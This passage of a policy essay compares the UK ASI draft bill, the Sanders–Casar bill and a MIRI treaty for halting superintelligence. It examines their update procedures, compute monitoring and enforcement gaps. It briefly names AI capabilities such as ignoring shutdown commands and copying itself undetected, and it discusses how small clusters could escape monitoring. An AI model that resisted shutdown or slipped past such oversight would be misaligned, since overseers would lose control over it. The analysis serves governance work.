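The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI write its May 2026 draft, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published its proposed law on 7 September, the day before Alex Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted from the introduced bill differs from the May draft's by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". That suggests the texts are close, but their updating procedures may still differ. An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with only a title and supply the full text later.

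In ControlAI's May draft, the home secretary starts nearly every update, and Parliament's role depends on what is changing.

| Change | Parliament's role |
|---|---|
| Add a resource besides compute | Either house can vote it down |
| Add a skill | Both houses must approve it |
| Add an accelerant | Both houses must approve it |
| Change the precautions developers must take | Either house can vote it down |
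| Order one developer to stop | None at first, then a written statement at each renewal |

The rule for accelerants contains a drafting error. Ministers add new ones under subsection 4, but subsection 5, which requires both houses' approval, refers to itself instead of subsection 4. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, and ministers could avoid the problem by seeking approval anyway.

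A more serious gap is that the draft sets no deadline for the home secretary to make the first lists, which must include compute, the four compulsory skills and automated AI research. A skill or accelerant counts as a precursor only once regulations specify it, and the law would take effect three months after royal assent. If the regulations weren't ready by then, prosecutors could enforce the ban on superintelligence itself, but not the bans on improving a skill or pursuing automated research. Once the six compulsory entries were listed, removing one would take a new Act of Parliament.

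Before setting precautions for developers, the home secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" explaining which dangers the precautions address, how each one helps, why together they are adequate and why they don't restrict more than necessary. The home secretary must review this assessment at least every six months and revise it if necessary. This schedule is demanding compared with existing laws, but it applies to the assessment, not the lists of precursors. A separate yearly report must cover emerging skills and accelerants abroad. This would give Parliament some warning of a gap but wouldn't oblige anybody to fill it.

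The home secretary can act faster by issuing an emergency direction to anyone who develops or operates a system in which a listed skill is near a level that threatens national security. The recipient need not have broken any law. A direction can last six months, and the home secretary can renew it any number of times after reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons. Ignoring a direction carries up to two years in prison. Because each direction applies to a named person or company, a home secretary could misuse one against a critic. The draft requires the home secretary to state the evidence and consider less restrictive measures, which would help a company challenge a direction in court.

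### The Sanders–Casar bill

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September describes a new cabinet-level agency, with a board of AI experts to give it independent scientific and technical advice. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems from development to use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

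The summary doesn't specify who would choose the board, how often it would report or whether the agency would have to respond. It also gives no procedure for changing a definition. If the bill has none either, Congress would have to amend the law, because the agency couldn't change a definition by reinterpreting it. The federal firearms bureau tried that with bump stocks and failed. The definition of superintelligence changed between the summary and the introduced bill, so other provisions may have changed too.

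The agency would also take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, in July 2010. It opened a year later, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. The pause on advanced AI would stay in force while the new agency was being set up, so a delay then would keep the law strict. After the pause, any delay in tightening an outdated rule would leave the law too lenient.

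### Three surprises

The table gives the earliest formal response to three invented examples of surprising news about AI. In each example, the news breaks on 1 March 2027, when all three measures are in force and their institutions are working.

| News on 1 March | MIRI agreement | British bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method cuts training compute tenfold | Lower limits on 1 March, lapsing on 31 March unless both countries agree | New accelerant, probably in late April | New agency rules, with no date in the summary |
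| A powerful system needs few AI chips | Wider research ban on 1 March, with the same 30-day limit | Order to a known developer on 1 March, if the dangerous skill is on the list | Ban may already apply, but no date for finding the system |
| A model that anyone can download proves dangerous | Lower post-training limit on 1 March, with the same 30-day limit | Orders to known operators on 1 March | Possession already illegal, but no date for removing copies |

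If somebody published a training method that needed less compute, the Director-General could cut the MIRI agreement's main limit to 10²³ FLOP the same day. Even without that decision, the agreement's list of approved methods would give some protection, because no run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use the new method until the technical body added it to the list. A compute limit becomes looser as training methods improve unless officials lower it, but a list of permitted techniques stays strict without any action.

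The danger would come from small clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Two years is long enough to make an illegal run impractical. With the new method, the same chips could produce a model as capable as the two-year one in 73 days. That run would still be illegal without approval, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

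To restore the two-year delay, the Director-General would have to cut the limit on cluster size to 1.6 H100s. When the agreement first takes effect, countries have 120 days to find and move clusters above the limit. An emergency cut would lapse after 30 days, long before countries could find and move the clusters of a much larger number of owners. Scher and colleagues expect even clusters of just under 100 chips to be difficult to find.

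The British bill sets no training limit that the method could make obsolete, and anyone who used the method to improve a listed skill would still be breaking the law. The home secretary could propose adding cheaper training to the list of accelerants. Approval by both houses often takes six weeks or more, and Parliament usually breaks around Easter (28 March in 2027). By late April, the new entry could stop further research in Britain, but it couldn't undo the method's publication.

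Monitoring under the British bill would become less effective sooner. The home secretary would have to give priority to the largest suppliers of AI computing, but if developers needed only a tenth as much computing, they could use small suppliers or buy their own chips. Monitoring would be easier to extend than to reduce, because the home secretary could add a supplier to the register by sending a notice but would need a vote of both houses to remove one. Officials would still have to know which suppliers to add.

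Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the effect would depend on how the law defined the "advanced AI" covered by the pause, and the summary doesn't give a definition. A definition based on capability would still work, but a compute limit would be ten times too high. After the pause, the agency would have to correct any compute limits in its own rules, which could take years under the ordinary procedure.

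Suppose a small team uses an approach other than today's machine learning to build a powerful system with only 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 AI chip could do that much computation in about 12 days, and a group of ordinary computers could do it more slowly.

The MIRI agreement already restricts research into such approaches, and the Director-General could widen the restriction on 1 March. Enforcing the restriction would be much harder, because the project would be below every training limit and wouldn't appear on any register of AI chips. The agreement presumes that anyone who breaks a training limit is trying to build superintelligence, but this team wouldn't have broken one. Its accusers would need evidence about the system or the research, probably from a whistleblower or an intelligence service. With credible evidence, countries could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort,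 military strikes.

Changing the training limits would help only if inspectors could also monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust if approaches that need far less computing succeeded. In that case, they write, governments would probably have to update the agreement, and enforcement might become substantially harder. The Council could amend it as soon as both countries agreed, but the countries might need years to develop a way to check compliance.

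The British definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on hardware, so the core prohibition would cover this system if it was dangerous enough. The home secretary could also stop the team's work on 1 March with an emergency direction, but only if the danger came from a listed skill. If the system's unusual ability was copying itself to other computers undetected, ministers might first have to add that skill to the list, which would again take until late April. They could act earlier with a suspension notice if they had reason to believe the team was breaking the law or likely to.

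Record-keeping would also have a gap, because the bill's definition of compute covers only chips designed or configured mainly for AI. The home secretary could add ordinary processors as a resource. Regulations of this kind normally take effect at least 21 days after Parliament receives them, so the change would start around 22 March. But nearly every business uses ordinary processors, so officials would learn very little from records of who bought them.

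The Sanders–Casar ban would also apply to any system that met its definition of superintelligence or had one of the forbidden precursor traits, regardless of hardware. But the agency would have to find the system first. It would monitor "frontier AI systems", and a project on a few office computers might not look like one until somebody tested the result. The advisory board could warn about the new approach, but the summary gives no deadline for the agency to act on a warning.

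A model's weights are its most important parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. Suppose anyone has been able to download a particular model's weights for a year, and testers then discover that it can break into well-defended computer systems by itself once users give it better instructions and tools.

Scher and colleagues don't think governments can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent people from greatly improving such models, and the Director-General could lower it again on 1 March. But in this example, users don't need to train the model further. The draft deliberately lets people keep running existing models. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so much of this use could happen outside monitored facilities.

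Banning the use of a model that falls short of superintelligence would probably require an amendment to the MIRI agreement. Either country could block the amendment, for instance to protect companies that depended on the model, and neither would face a deadline for deciding. Scher and colleagues give this problem as a reason to halt AI development early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive inspections.

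In Britain, the home secretary could immediately send emergency directions to known operators. But each direction needs a recipient, and thousands of people might have copies of the model. The draft bill forbids operating a superintelligence, but not owning or running a lesser model with a listed skill. Anybody who hadn't received a direction could therefore keep using the model, as long as they didn't use it to break other laws or improve a listed skill. The bill also doesn't cover activity wholly abroad.

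The Sanders–Casar bill is stricter on this point because, as Reason described it, possessing a system with a precursor trait would be illegal, without any official having to update the ban. If a model were found to have such a trait after its release, people would have been breaking the law since they downloaded it, even though nobody knew about the trait. The agency could supervise the removal of the dangerous ability from the developer's copy, but it would have no practical way to find all the other copies. The summary doesn't specify whether owners would get time to delete theirs before facing prosecution.

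### Criticism and replies

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI plan, also make some of the strongest criticisms of it. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they expect advances in AI to weaken it. At threefold annual progress, they write, no inspection system short of a draconian one would last more than a few years.

They are also unsure how to verify the ban on research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was still in progress, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points and described the proposed checks as a "kitchen sink approach".

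Scher also warned that once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors will have to find out whether anyone is using a model for research, which is much harder than tracking people. The November draft assumed that the models of August 2025 couldn't substantially advance superintelligence just by running. Given METR's findings on Anthropic's models, that may no longer be true of the newest ones.

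The draft's numbers could also become outdated before any treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP based on mid-2025 methods, and they point out that the START I nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Even if an AI agreement took two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then match one that had needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if training became three times as efficient each year, or 10²⁶ FLOP if it became ten times as efficient. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study, so negotiators could choose new ones before signing. The cluster limit has already changed, from about eight H100s in Scher's talk to 16 in the published draft.

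A more common objection is that governments don't want such an agreement. MIRI replied in 2026 that many policies lack political support until a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public concern changes that. It suggested that the United States and China start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and notifying each other of large training runs, and negotiate binding limits later. Political support has changed suddenly before, but Scher's talk listed acting too late among the plan's main risks, partly because countries would have more time to hide chips.

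The British government declined to support Sobel's bill because it wasn't the "right approach", Figueiredo reported. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government, had told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that Britain already regulated AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

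Sobel and ControlAI see the bill as a first step towards an international agreement, which it would require the home secretary to seek. This partly answers the objection that developers could move abroad, though they could still do so until other countries agreed. Even if Parliament passed the bill, a home secretary who disliked it could review the precautionary assessment every six months, as required, and never propose a new skill or accelerant.

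The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar weakness. Pinsent Masons pointed out that it conflicts with the Trump administration's AI policy. Even if Congress overrode a veto, the president would nominate the new agency's head and could leave the post empty. The pause would remain law, but the agency responsible for detecting violations might barely function.
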